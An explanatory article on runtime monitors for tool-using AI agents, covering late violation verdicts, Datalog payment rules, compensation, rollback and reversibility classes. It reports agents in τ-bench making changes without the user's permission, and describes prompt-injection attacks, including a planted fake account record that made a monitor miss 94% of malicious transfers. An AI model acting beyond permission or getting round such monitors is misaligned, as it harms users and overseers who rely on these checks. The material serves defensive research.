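# Compensating actions when a violation is detected after an agent has acted

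## Background: rules, verdicts and side effects in an agent's run

A compensating action is a new action that makes up for an earlier one that has already taken effect. The idea comes from database research. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) gives the example of an underpaid employee, whose employer leaves the original payment unchanged and makes a second one for the difference. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which companies let place orders, move money and write to customers. For some rules, it may take until the next day to tell whether an agent's action broke them.

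### Agents, traces and monitors

A tool-using agent is a language model that can call other programs, called tools, and chooses which to call, with what inputs and in what order. One tool might search a mailbox and another might send money. The trace is the time-ordered record of the agent's run: the messages, tool calls, results and any human approvals. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses only the trace. The method neither observes nor restricts what the model computes before making a call.

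Some tool calls only fetch information, while others have side effects, which are changes outside the agent such as a payment, a deleted file or a sent email. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between sessions, side effects often cannot be literally undone because the agent does not own what it changed. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey expose any rollback mechanism.

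A monitor is a program that reads the trace and checks whether the agent has broken a rule. It needs the history because a single call often looks harmless. Kekatos and colleagues compare two banking runs with the same three calls: the agent reads an inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one run, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice, and the money goes to an account that the lookup shows belongs to a past trading partner. In the other, an attacker has planted a payment instruction in an email, and the money goes to an account that appears only in that email. The monitor has to use the earlier entries in the trace to tell the two runs apart, because the final call doesn't distinguish them.

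The monitor's output at a given moment is its verdict, which can be satisfied, violated or inconclusive. A verdict can be inconclusive because the monitor has access only to the run so far. In *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams*, Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2019) call this verdict "unknown" and also use it for gaps in the record, such as messages that arrive late or never.

Monitors can also block actions before they take effect. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that sits outside the agent and intercepts each call that has a side effect. It checks the call against the company's policy and the history so far, then releases or blocks it. The guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the facts in its database match what happened.

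### A payment and its rule

A company uses an agent to handle purchasing, and an invoice has just arrived from a supplier. At 09:01 the agent updates a row in the company's ledger to show the invoice as paid. At 09:02 it pays the supplier $4,800. At 09:03 it emails the supplier to confirm. The company has a rule that every payment above $1,000 must have a manager's approval on the log no later than 24 hours after the payment. The log, which is the trace in this example, does not contain an approval yet. The agent has not skipped a step, because the rule lets a manager approve the payment afterwards. A company may well want this for invoices that arrive while every manager is busy.

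A monitor can check a rule only if it is written in a form that a computer can evaluate. One such form is Datalog, a small logic language from the 1970s. A Datalog program consists of facts and rules for deriving further facts from them. In a rule, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and".

```
approved(P)  :- payment(P, Amount, T), manager_approval(P, S), S <= T + 1440.
violation(P) :- payment(P, Amount, T), Amount > 1000, not approved(P).
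```

Here `T` is the time of the payment and `S` the time of the approval, both in minutes from midnight on the first day (1,440 minutes is 24 hours). The first line defines payment `P` as approved if the log holds a manager's approval for it from no later than 24 hours after the payment. The second defines `P` as a violation if it exceeds $1,000 and is not approved. Palumbo and colleagues use almost the same form for a rule that blocks a protected call when no approval is present. Their version requires the approval before the call, so the rule can be checked before the call runs.

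The `not` in the second line is negation as failure, which treats a fact as false when it cannot be derived from the available records. At 09:02, or minute 542, the monitor's database gains the fact `payment(p1, 4800, 542)`. The database holds no approval for `p1`, so the monitor cannot derive `approved(p1)` and instead derives `violation(p1)` within the minute.

Suppose a manager approves the payment at 15:00, which adds `manager_approval(p1, 900)` to the database. Minute 900 is well before the deadline of minute 1,982, so `approved(p1)` now follows and `violation(p1)` no longer does. Adding a fact removed an earlier conclusion, although nobody corrected or deleted a record. This cannot happen in ordinary mathematics, where adding axioms never invalidates a theorem.

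The violation at 09:02 was therefore a provisional violation, which a later event could cancel, because it was based on what the trace lacked so far. A settled violation is one that no continuation of the run can cancel. If no manager approves by 09:02 the next day, when the window closes, the violation becomes settled, and an approval at 10:00 that morning would be too late.

| Time | What happens | Does `violation(p1)` follow? | Can a later entry cancel it? |
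|---|---|---|---|
| 09:01 | The agent updates the ledger row | No | – |
| 09:02 | The agent pays $4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| 09:03 | The agent emails the supplier | Yes | Yes |
| 15:00, in one continuation | A manager approves the payment | No | – |
| 09:02 the next day, in the other | The window closes with no approval | Yes | No |

The two lines of Datalog give the same answer at 09:03 and a day later because they don't refer to the current time. To distinguish the provisional violation from the settled one, the monitor must also compare the current time with the deadline. Such a monitor returns "inconclusive" for the payment until the window closes, and "violated" afterwards.

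*Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for another purchasing agent. The agent completes an order after receiving notice that the order's approval no longer holds, and it must then cancel the order by a checkpoint. The paper classes the duty to cancel as pending until the checkpoint. At the checkpoint the duty becomes due, and a missing cancellation can count as a violation.

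A missing record does not always show that an event didn't happen. If the log contains no cancellation, the agent may never have cancelled, or nobody may have recorded the channel through which it did. In the second case, Yu and colleagues return "undetermined". *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) is just as strict. It holds that the records support a violation only if every run that could have produced them breaks the rule, and that a missing record is never evidence of absence. Negation as failure, by contrast, treats an event as not having happened if there is no record of it.

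How much this matters depends on the wording of the rule and the quality of the log. The payment rule requires an approval *on the log*, so a manager's unlogged telephone approval does not satisfy it. If the monitor has the complete log, the missing entry is itself the breach. With poorer records, the method produces many false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in what an agent reads, against five general rules of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval". None of the 6,899 runs contains an explicit approval, so the condition could never hold, and the rules flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs. A simple filter on the type of action would have reached the same verdicts.

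The fault lies in the benchmark's setup, because the user sends only one message, at the start of each run, and has no later turn in which to approve anything. τ-bench is a set of customer-service tasks whose policy requires the agent to confirm changes with the user. Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before the change in 1,039 of 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs.

The other obstacle is missing timestamps. None of the three attack and safety benchmarks they audited has real ones, so nobody could evaluate the payment rule on them. They propose twelve fields for every trace entry, including the timestamp and approval identifier that the payment rule needs. The fields also include the state before and after the action, which is useful when somebody has to correct the action's effects.

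### What remains the next morning

By 09:02 the next day the violation is certain, and all three side effects are a day old. The rule concerns only the payment, but the ledger row and the email depend on the payment, so a repair has to deal with them too.

An effect commits at the moment it becomes permanent or visible to others. Gray describes a transaction as a group of changes with exactly two possible outcomes: it commits, or it aborts and none of its effects survive. After a commit, only further transactions can alter the effects. A single transaction around all three of the agent's steps would have made the next morning simple, but the steps run on three different systems. The ledger commits in the company's database, the payment at the bank, and the email on arrival at the supplier's mail server. No single abort covers them. (Database researchers have a name, saga, for a sequence of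 separately committed steps that each come with a compensation.)

Rollback means returning a system to a state saved earlier. The ledger row is the easy part to roll back because the company owns the ledger and still has the previous version of the row. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) treats a side effect as reversible if the software that runs the agent can restore the prior state from a recent snapshot without coordinating with anybody outside. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) adds that exact restoration requires that no outside party has seen the changed state or acted on it. If an external auditor copied the row at noon, restoring it leaves the auditor with the wrong figure.

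Bookkeepers might still object to the rollback because, as Gray recounts, a cardinal rule of their trade is never to alter the books. They mark the error and add a new entry that compensates for it. Their objection has a practical basis here, because if the company only restores the row, its ledger shows an unpaid invoice while its bank account is $4,800 short.

The company cannot roll back the payment because it cannot reset the bank's records to an earlier state. It can ask for compensation, a new action that makes up for the earlier one. The supplier agrees to a refund less a $150 fee, so the company gets back $4,650. The $150 is residue, which is whatever remains of an action's effects after rollback or compensation.

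*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a holiday-booking agent in much the same position. The agent can get a flight hold refunded and cancel a hotel reservation for a fee, but it cannot take back a confirmation email. If the paper's system aborts a booking and a cancellation leaves a cost behind, it marks the outcome "unresolved" rather than counting it as a clean recovery, and reports it to the human operator.

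A fee is a known amount, but Waghmare and Sufi warn that a refund alone does not show that an action's consequences are limited. The supplier may have shipped the goods because of the payment, or used the money to pay someone else, and the refund would not undo either.

That leaves the email, which nobody can unsend. The agent can send a correction, which is compensation of a sort, but the supplier has still read that the invoice is paid. Deleting the message would not help either, because readers may still know what it said, as Waghmare and Sufi point out for public posts, so almost the whole effect is residue. Some systems therefore concentrate on the time before the message is sent. *Cordon* (2026), a design for transactions in agent systems, holds external effects until the system has validated the whole transaction. Once an effect has gone out, the design leaves it to audit or compensation.

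The company can therefore respond at two points. While the violation is provisional, its system can allow the agent's actions, block them, queue them until an approval arrives or the window closes, or ask a person to decide. After the violation has settled, the system can restore the ledger, request the refund, send a correction to the supplier, hand the case to a person, or record the breach and leave the effects as they are.

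## Why a violation can become certain only after the action

The verdict on the payment comes late because the rule gives the manager a day to approve it, so no record available at 09:02 could have shown whether the rule would be broken. In other cases, the agent breaks a rule at the moment it acts, but the verdict is late because the monitor's records are incomplete, wrong or out of date. A better log or a faster monitor could have prevented those actions.

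### Five causes of a late verdict

A rule about later events keeps the verdict open until the events happen or a deadline passes. The trace of the unapproved payment is very short:

```
09:02            payment(p1, 4800)
09:02 next day   (the window closes, no approval on the log)
```

The log has no entry for the deadline, because nothing happened then. If the agent was idle overnight, the log at the deadline is identical to the log at midnight, so a timer has to start the monitor's check. Other duties have no deadline. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that must close every file it opens. An open file is not yet a violation while the agent is still running.

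Negation over an incomplete log can hide a breach completely. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, describe a monitor for agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools. One rule required an integrity check after the agent wrote an archive and before it deleted the original file. The log held a single relevant entry:

```
run secure_archive.py
```

The script wrote an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original. Neither step appeared in the log, so the monitor found no deletion and reported no violation. Someone would have to read the script or open the archive to discover the breach.

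A monitor can also report a violation that did not occur. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) uses a simulated rover that inspects a nuclear site and may abandon its mission only if there is gamma radiation. If the rover turns back and the log holds no gamma reading, a standard monitor returns "violated", although the sensor may have failed. The paper's solution is to store "there is radiation" and "there is no radiation" as two separate facts. A log can then contain neither, and the monitor no longer treats a missing reading as a negative one.

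A monitor can also have a complete log and be slow to read it. Suppose the company bans payments to accounts that are not on its supplier list:

```
time     agent                       monitor has read up to
09:02    pays an unlisted account    08:58
09:03    sends an email              09:00
09:07    (finished)                  09:02
```

The monitor could have decided this rule at 09:02, but it reaches the entry five minutes later. FORGE, the monitor that checks each call against Datalog rules, avoids this problem by holding the call until it has processed every earlier event that may have influenced the call. The wait can be short, and Palumbo and colleagues measured a median decision time below one millisecond on τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench. VIGIL takes 0.27 seconds to check a trace, plus about four seconds for a language model to translate the written rules, though a company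 can store and reuse the translation. Other designs let the agent act before the monitor has finished checking and compensate for violations afterwards.

Facts can arrive late or turn out to be wrong:

```
Monday 09:02      payment(p2, 900)
Wednesday 10:00   correction: the amount of p2 was $1,900
```

A $900 payment needs no approval, so the monitor reports no violation on Monday. On Wednesday, the amount is corrected to $1,900, which does need approval. The approval window has already closed, so the violation is settled at once, and there is no provisional stage in which a manager could act. The reverse correction, from $1,900 to $900, would cancel a violation that had looked settled. "Settled" therefore means that no later event can cancel the violation, assuming the existing entries are right.

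The remaining cause is evidence that is spread over several steps. Suppose the company adds a rule that payments on the same invoice count together, and that a total above $1,000 needs approval in advance:

```
09:02   payment(p3, 900)   invoice 118
09:40   payment(p4, 900)   invoice 118
```

A checker that examines one call at a time approves both payments, so nobody finds the breach until someone reviews the whole trace. A monitor that keeps the history can block `p4`, but by then `p3` has been sent and the invoice is half paid.

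Li and colleagues found a case of this kind in a recorded run on dashcam video. The agent estimated the camera's motion and passed the estimate to the next tool without the validation the rules required. The final output passed its own format check, so every individual call looked correct. Li and colleagues tested several monitors on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule, often because of the order of steps or a value passed between them. AgentSpec and Progent, which check each call when the agent proposes it, detected 34 and 40 of these violations, respectively. VIGIL, which checks the whole trace, detected 69 and raised false alarms on 8 of the 80 harmless runs.

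### Three verdicts, and a refinement with four

Runtime verification, the field that studies such monitors, bases a verdict on all the ways the run could continue. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) sets out the standard terms for linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for rules about the order of events. A finite trace is a bad prefix if the run breaks the rule however it continues, and a good prefix if the run satisfies the rule however it continues. The verdict on any other trace is inconclusive.

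*Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) gives an equivalent definition using sets. Let P be the set of complete runs that obey the rule, and let C(u) be the set of complete runs that begin with the finite trace u.

```
verdict(u) = satisfied      if C(u) ⊆ P
             violated       if C(u) ∩ P = ∅
             inconclusive   otherwise
```

Each new event rules out some continuations, so C(u) can only shrink as the trace grows. If C(u) lies entirely inside or entirely outside P, it stays there, so a conclusive verdict is final. This argument assumes that events are added only at the end of the trace. The correction to `p2` changed an entry in the middle, which produced a different trace with different continuations, so a conclusive verdict on the original trace may not hold for the corrected one.

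At 09:02 on the day of the $4,800 payment, the verdict is inconclusive because a manager may still approve in time. It was also inconclusive at 09:01, before the agent had paid anything. It will remain inconclusive after an approval at 15:00, because the rule covers every payment above $1,000 and the agent may make another one tomorrow that no manager approves. A company would want to tell these three situations apart.

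Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart proposed a four-valued logic, RV-LTL, that replaces the inconclusive verdict of three-valued monitoring with two verdicts. The verdict is "presumably true" if the trace would satisfy the rule if the run stopped there, and "presumably false" otherwise.

| Time | Three-valued verdict | Four-valued verdict | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:01, no large payment yet | Inconclusive | Presumably true | No violation |
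| 09:02, payment without approval | Inconclusive | Presumably false | Provisional violation |
| 15:00, in one continuation, a manager approves | Inconclusive | Presumably true | No violation |
| The next day, in the other, the window has closed | Violated | False | Settled violation |

The two lines of Datalog in the worked example derive a violation whenever the four-valued verdict is "presumably false" or "false".

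The verdict "presumably false" means that something is outstanding and does not express a probability. Even if the company's managers approved every payment within the hour, the verdict on each payment would still be "presumably false" until the approval arrived. The company would need its own past records to estimate how often approval fails to arrive.

### Rules that no finite trace can decide

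Suppose the company drops the 24-hour limit and requires only that a manager eventually approve every payment above $1,000. While a payment is unapproved, a manager could still approve it. Even after all such payments have been approved, the agent could make another that no manager ever approves. Every finite trace can therefore continue in ways that obey the rule and in ways that break it, so the verdict stays inconclusive for as long as the agent runs.

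Fischer's example has the same form: every request is eventually followed by an answer. Such rules are common. Fischer cites a count by Bauer and colleagues, in which the monitor returns "inconclusive" on every finite trace for 43 of 97 formulas selected from a collection of common patterns in software specifications. The proportion could well be lower among rules for agents, because the collection describes software in general and company policies may contain more deadlines.

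A rule is monitorable if every finite trace has at least one extension on which the verdict is conclusive. The 24-hour payment rule is monitorable because any trace can be extended with a large payment followed by more than a day without approval, a violation that no later event can reverse.

A rule that fails the test can still be useful on some runs. Ciccone and colleagues discuss one that allows a run to begin in only two ways. If it begins with event *a*, event *b* must eventually follow. If it begins with *c*, event *d* must keep recurring for ever. A run that begins with anything else breaks the rule immediately, and a run that begins with *a* satisfies it once *b* occurs. After *c*, however, no finite trace can show whether the run satisfies the rule. Ciccone and colleagues construct a monitor that detects this situation and stops, so it does not keep watching a run that can never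 yield a verdict.

They also show that when only a rule's violations matter, a monitor can check a safety rule in its place. A safety rule is one whose every violation shows up on some finite trace. Every rule has a closest safety rule that permits at least the same runs, and they prove that monitors for the two return "violated" on exactly the same traces. This doesn't help the company with the rule about eventual approval, because that rule has no bad prefixes and its closest safety rule therefore permits every run.

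Fischer replaces the missing verdict with a prediction. The method treats the monitored system as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one, with fixed probabilities. The monitor assumes that the states and transitions seen so far make up the whole system, predicts whether the run will satisfy the rule, and attaches a confidence level. If the number of states is finite and a lower bound on the transition probabilities is known, Fischer proves that the prediction is eventually correct and that the confidence then grows without limit. A language-model agent may not fit these assumptions well, since its next action can depend on everything it has read. The monitor can also reverse a prediction, so the method cannot make a provisional violation certain.

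For the company, the simplest solution is to put the deadline back.

### Moving the decision before the action

A monitor can decide a rule before an action if the rule refers only to the proposed call and to what came before it. The payment rule becomes one of these if the company requires the approval first. In the Datalog version, this takes a change to one condition:

```
approved(P) :- payment(P, Amount, T), manager_approval(P, S), S <= T.
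```

When the agent proposes the payment, the monitor adds it to the database as if it had happened and evaluates the rules. If they derive `violation(P)`, the monitor blocks the call. The program still uses negation as failure, but it now applies to a period that has ended. Nothing that happens after 09:02 can create an approval from before 09:02, so if the log is complete and up to date, the absence of an approval is final.

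Such rules can also include time limits that look backwards. Kekatos and colleagues wrote one in metric first-order temporal logic, a notation for rules about data and elapsed time. Their rule allows an agent to export data only if somebody consented within the previous 24 hours. In their test log, an export 12 hours after consent passes, an export 48 hours after consent is a violation, and the same export passes again after new consent. They wrote the log themselves, so the test shows what the notation can express but not how often agents break such rules.

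The strict rule is less flexible than the original. Any run that obeys the strict rule also obeys the original, since an approval before the payment meets the deadline of 24 hours after it, but some runs that obey the original break the strict rule. For example, the original rule accepts the run in which a manager approves at 15:00, after the payment, whereas the strict rule makes the supplier wait almost six hours for the money.

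The τ-bench recordings give a rough idea of how often a strict rule would interrupt an agent. Kekatos and colleagues found a call that changes something in 88.7% of the runs, but explicit permission beforehand in only 52.5%. In more than a third of all runs, the agent made a change without permission that their text search could recognise, though some of those users may have agreed in words that the search missed.

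A more precise condition can reduce the interruptions. Kekatos and colleagues compared two rules on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A rule that flags every transfer without an approval caught 79.2% of the successful attacks but flagged 44.0% of the harmless runs. A rule that flags only transfers to accounts absent from the earlier account data caught 70.0% of the attacks and flagged 24.0% of the harmless runs. The comparison included only 25 harmless runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

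An early decision also depends heavily on the entries available then, and an attacker may be able to write some of them. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that listed the attacker's account in the format of a genuine record, the second rule missed 94% of the transfers it had previously caught. They then changed the rule to accept an account only if it came from the answer to a lookup the agent itself had made. The planted line no longer worked, and the detection rate stayed the same.

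There is an intermediate option for the payment rule. The company can keep the 24-hour window and block new payments while an earlier one is overdue:

```
overdue(P) :- violation(P), payment(P, Amount, T), now(N), N > T + 1440.
block(Q)   :- proposed_payment(Q), overdue(P).
```

Here `violation` has its original meaning and `now(N)` gives the current minute. The manager still has a day to approve, and the monitor can evaluate the block before each new payment. The rule does nothing about the payment already overdue, and it would not prevent a series of unapproved payments during the first day.

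An agent can fulfill some duties only after it acts. It cannot close a file before opening it, or send a receipt for a payment it has not made. An approval can come before a payment because it does not depend on the payment having happened.

### How current rule languages treat later events

FORGE evaluates its rules only when the agent attempts an action, using the facts available at that moment. If the company enters the original 24-hour rule as a reason to deny a payment, FORGE finds no approval at 09:02 and blocks the call, so the rule works as "approval before payment" even though nobody changed its wording. If the company leaves the rule out, FORGE lets the payment through and does not return to it at the deadline.

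FORGE can block a call that breaks a rule about the past before the call runs, but the effect on task success varies. On AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues combined a defence that repeats the user's request with a rule about where the data in a call came from. The rule cut the share of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 62.5% compared with 83.7%. On τ²-Bench, the rules raised task success from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. FORGE returns an explanation with each blocked call, so the agent can try something else.

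Metric first-order temporal logic can also express conditions on the future, but Kekatos and colleagues used only conditions on the past. They measured when their five general rules first raised an alarm in 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks. The alarm came before the final harmful call in 52.4% of them, at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. An alarm at the call is still early enough if the monitor can intercept the call. The 52.4% figure probably overstates how well the rules detect attacks, because they flag every risky type of action on AgentDojo, so an early alarm may have concerned something the user had asked for.

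The pattern was different on STAC, a benchmark of attacks in which innocent-looking calls lead to a harmful last step. The alarm came early in only 11.8% of the chains, at the last step in 61.5%, and never in the remaining 26.7%.

In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that writes a new policy for each task from the user's request, in the form of a pattern of permitted call sequences. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to read the invoices first and then pay Acme the amount on the invoice. Sapien allows a call if the calls so far, together with the new one, form the beginning of a permitted sequence. It does not check that the agent finishes the sequence. If a policy listed a payment followed by a request for approval, the agent could pay and stop, and Sapien would have nothing to block. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that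 Sapien prevents forbidden calls but cannot ensure that required ones happen.

The test of what Sapien could prevent assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent. Sapien's policies ruled out between 93% and 95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, depending on the model. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, they ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks, while a simple list of permitted tools ruled out 32.4%. The policies made between one and five of the 97 AgentDojo tasks fail. Some failures came from conditions that were too exact, such as a policy that required "London Luxury Hotel" where the database had "London Luxury".

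Agent-C, Kamath and colleagues' system, can express duties about later calls. Before each call, it uses a solver to check whether any continuation of the trace would obey the rules. If none would, the call would create what runtime verification calls a bad prefix, and Agent-C blocks it. Kamath and colleagues considered requiring every continuation to obey the rules, but rejected this as too strict because a trace may have bad continuations that never happen. When the agent wants to finish, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace and runs the solver again. RV-LTL uses the same test to choose between "presumably true" and "presumably false". If a duty is still outstanding, the run ends with an error marker and the duty remains unmet. For example, a file that the agent left open stays open.

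Kamath and colleagues report that every τ-bench run with Agent-C conformed to the rules. Without it, 77.4% of runs conformed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5. Agent-C also raised the share of tasks completed within the rules, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The rules they describe in detail, such as identifying the customer before opening an order, concern the past or the current state of the shop's records, and a check before the call works best for rules of this kind. Their formal guarantee covers only runs that end without the error marker.

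VIGIL divides its rules in a similar way. It checks prohibitions and preconditions before each call, because no later event can repair a breach of either. If a rule requires a later action, VIGIL waits until the run ends to judge whether that action happened. A rule can also set a deadline for the action, counted in log entries rather than time. VIGIL found its 69 violations in completed recordings, so the number measures detection, not how many harmful actions it would have stopped.

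None of the five enforces the payment rule as the company wrote it. The table assumes that the agent's run ends with the email at 09:03 and that a manager approves at 15:00.

| System | Described by | Closest rule it enforces directly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | Palumbo and colleagues | Approval before payment | Blocks the payment at 09:02 |
| Past-only temporal logic | Kekatos and colleagues | Approval before payment | Flags the payment at 09:02 |
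| Sapien | Tiffany and colleagues | Payment at a permitted point in the sequence | Allows the payment, with no later check |
| Agent-C | Kamath and colleagues | Approval by the end of the run | Ends the run with an error at 09:03 |
| VIGIL | Li and colleagues | Approval by the end of the run | Reports a violation at 09:03 |

Agent-C and VIGIL come closest, since both accept an approval that follows the payment. But they treat the end of the run as the deadline, almost 24 hours too soon, so they count the manager's valid approval as missing. To give its managers the full day, a company has to keep the case open after the agent finishes and set a timer for 09:02 the next morning.

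## Which actions can be undone, and how saved state is restored

When the approval window closes at 09:02 the next day, the company can restore its ledger row only if a program saved the old version before the agent changed it. Similarly, a deleted file can be restored if the tool moved it to a backup folder, but may not be recoverable if the tool erased it. Before the agent acts, the company therefore has to know whether it could undo the action, even though the verdict may come a day later.

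Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that the less reversible an action is, the more confident a system should be before acting that the user wants it. They rank reversibility above other risk factors because it determines whether a mistake can be remedied at all.

### Protected and real actions

Gray sorts the actions in a transaction into three types. An unprotected action, such as writing to a temporary file, needs no undoing. The system can and must undo a protected action, such as an ordinary database update, if the transaction aborts. A real action, such as operating a cash dispenser or an airplane wing, cannot be undone.

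For each protected action, the system writes the old and new values to a log. If the transaction aborts, it uses the log to restore the old values. Gray compares the log to the string Theseus unrolled on his way into the Labyrinth. Following the string back undid his journey but did not revive the Minotaur he had killed.

The system first logs its intention to perform a real action, then performs the action when the transaction commits. It must know an action's type before running it, because a withdrawal cannot be postponed once the machine has dispensed the cash.

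In the worked example, the ledger update is a protected action, which can be undone, and the email is a real action, which cannot. The payment falls between the two. Gray treats a completed dealing with another organisation as a separate transaction, so the payment can only be compensated for.

### Five classes of reversibility

Gray's types work best when one system runs all the actions and keeps the log. An agent's tools may belong to many systems, so Waghmare and Sufi propose sorting each tool into one of five classes in advance. They applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

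| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Reading rows from a database | Act | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Committing files in Git, a program that records versions of files | Act, then notify | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Creating a database table, which the agent can later drop | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 (3.4%) |
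| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab that holds a draft | Ask every time | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Sending a message to an outsider | Never act without explicit permission | 115 (21.5%) |

A tool belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions:

1. A complete record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the call.
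2. The agent, or the person it acts for, already has the authority to write that state back without anybody else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may meet the first condition and neither of the others.

By these criteria, the ledger update is R1 if the company's software saved the row and no outsider has read the new version. The payment is R3 because a refund needs the supplier's agreement. A contract that guaranteed refunds for a fixed fee would make it R2. The email is R4.

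The class assumes that a call works as intended, so a faulty tool may have effects that are harder to undo than its class suggests. If a call has several effects, the least reversible one determines the class. An unknown tool counts as R4. A company can move some tools to R1 by saving the earlier state, but the system must confirm before each call that the copy exists. Saving a copy of a file does not change the class of a payment or an email.

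Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 are labeled R4 and only 31 are labeled R1. Waghmare and Sufi drafted these labels with AI assistance, and the one human review gives reason to doubt them. Sufi rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. These ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools, were less reversible for 67, and were more reversible for six. The disagreement was greatest for R1, where Sufi reviewed all 31 tools and confirmed the label for one. Part of the difference came from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it. A single reviewer who is also a coauthor can't settle which labels are right, but exact restoration may well be rarer than the registry suggests.

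MCP servers can already attach hints to their tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into classes for the 481 tools where a comparison was possible, and 118 of the resulting classes differed from the draft label. The translation never produces R2, because there is no hint for a refund or similar remedy. If a company required approval for tools classed R2 or higher, using the hints instead of the registry would exempt 20 tools that need approval under the registry and add 41 that don't. Ten of the 20 are labelled irreversible in the registry but read-only in the hints.

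### How often the classes would interrupt an agent

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from AgentDojo and τ²-Bench and counted the calls that would have needed approval. Their system requires approval for every call in R2 to R4. Once the agent has read any data, the system also classifies calls that could send data out as R4, unless the company has approved the destination.

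An attack succeeded in 47 of the runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible in 29 of these. The table shows how many of those actions each policy would have held for approval, and how many approvals it would have required in the harmless runs.

| Policy | Attack actions held, of 29 | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before severe actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
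| Ask before every change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes, with web reads as a possible leak | 29 | 1,904 |
| Reversibility classes, with web reads as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The 11 additional attack actions are all held because the system assumes that reading a web page may disclose private data, which the requested address can contain. Without that assumption, the classes hold the same number of attack actions as a rule that requires approval before every change, with four fewer approval requests in 1,209 runs.

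The classes therefore did little to reduce interruptions. Of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. Saving files in advance removed just one request from the harmless runs, because few recorded calls were qualifying file edits. The replay can't show how the agent would have continued after a refusal, or whether a person would have made the right decision.

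### What restoring a snapshot does

A snapshot is a saved copy of part of a system's state, and restoring it brings back only what the copy includes. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with Git. Normally, they could reverse a commit with a command that moves the branch back and leaves the files alone. When the commit completed a merge of two branches, the same command restored the branch and the files but not the markers of the unfinished merge. In SQLite, a small database program, dropping a newly created table sometimes left behind an internal table for numbering rows. Both differences are minor, but a company that checked only the files or only the new table would have missed them.

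You may not be able to tell from a tool's name how much can be restored. In one test, reopening a closed browser tab restored an unsaved draft from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three browsers restored a draft from a rich-text editor. All these cases have the same R3 label.

The timing of the snapshot also affects what can be restored. Gray's log records the old value at every protected action, so the system can undo one action without changing the others. Other systems save everything at intervals, which is simpler, but restoring then removes all changes since the last save, including good ones. The company must also keep the copy until the last possible verdict. A copy that expires after seven days lasts long enough for the 24-hour payment rule, but not for a correction to the records that arrives in the second week.

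By the time of a late verdict, other people may have worked on the same data. Suppose the agent wrongly changes the payment terms in a file about a supplier, and a colleague later updates the contact:

| | Before the agent's edit | After the agent's edit | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 30 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Contact | Ms Ortiz | Ms Ortiz | Mr Lund |

Restoring the snapshot corrects the terms but also brings back Ms Ortiz. A three-way merge compares all three versions, reverses the changes between the first and second, and keeps those between the second and third. This gives 30 days and Mr Lund. If the colleague had instead changed the terms to 45 days, both edits would affect the same line, and a person would have to choose between them.

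Waghmare and Sufi compared three methods on four small text files. With no later edit, every method restored the file. The other results were also the same for all four files:

| Later edit by somebody else | Restore the whole snapshot | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| In another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file as it is | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
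| On the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file as it is | Leaves the file as it is |

Leaving the file alone protects the colleague's work, but the agent's mistake stays in place until somebody deals with it.

Databases allow a similar check on a single row. The program that restores the ledger can include the value it expects to find:

```
UPDATE invoices SET status = 'unpaid'
WHERE id = 117 AND status = 'paid';
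```

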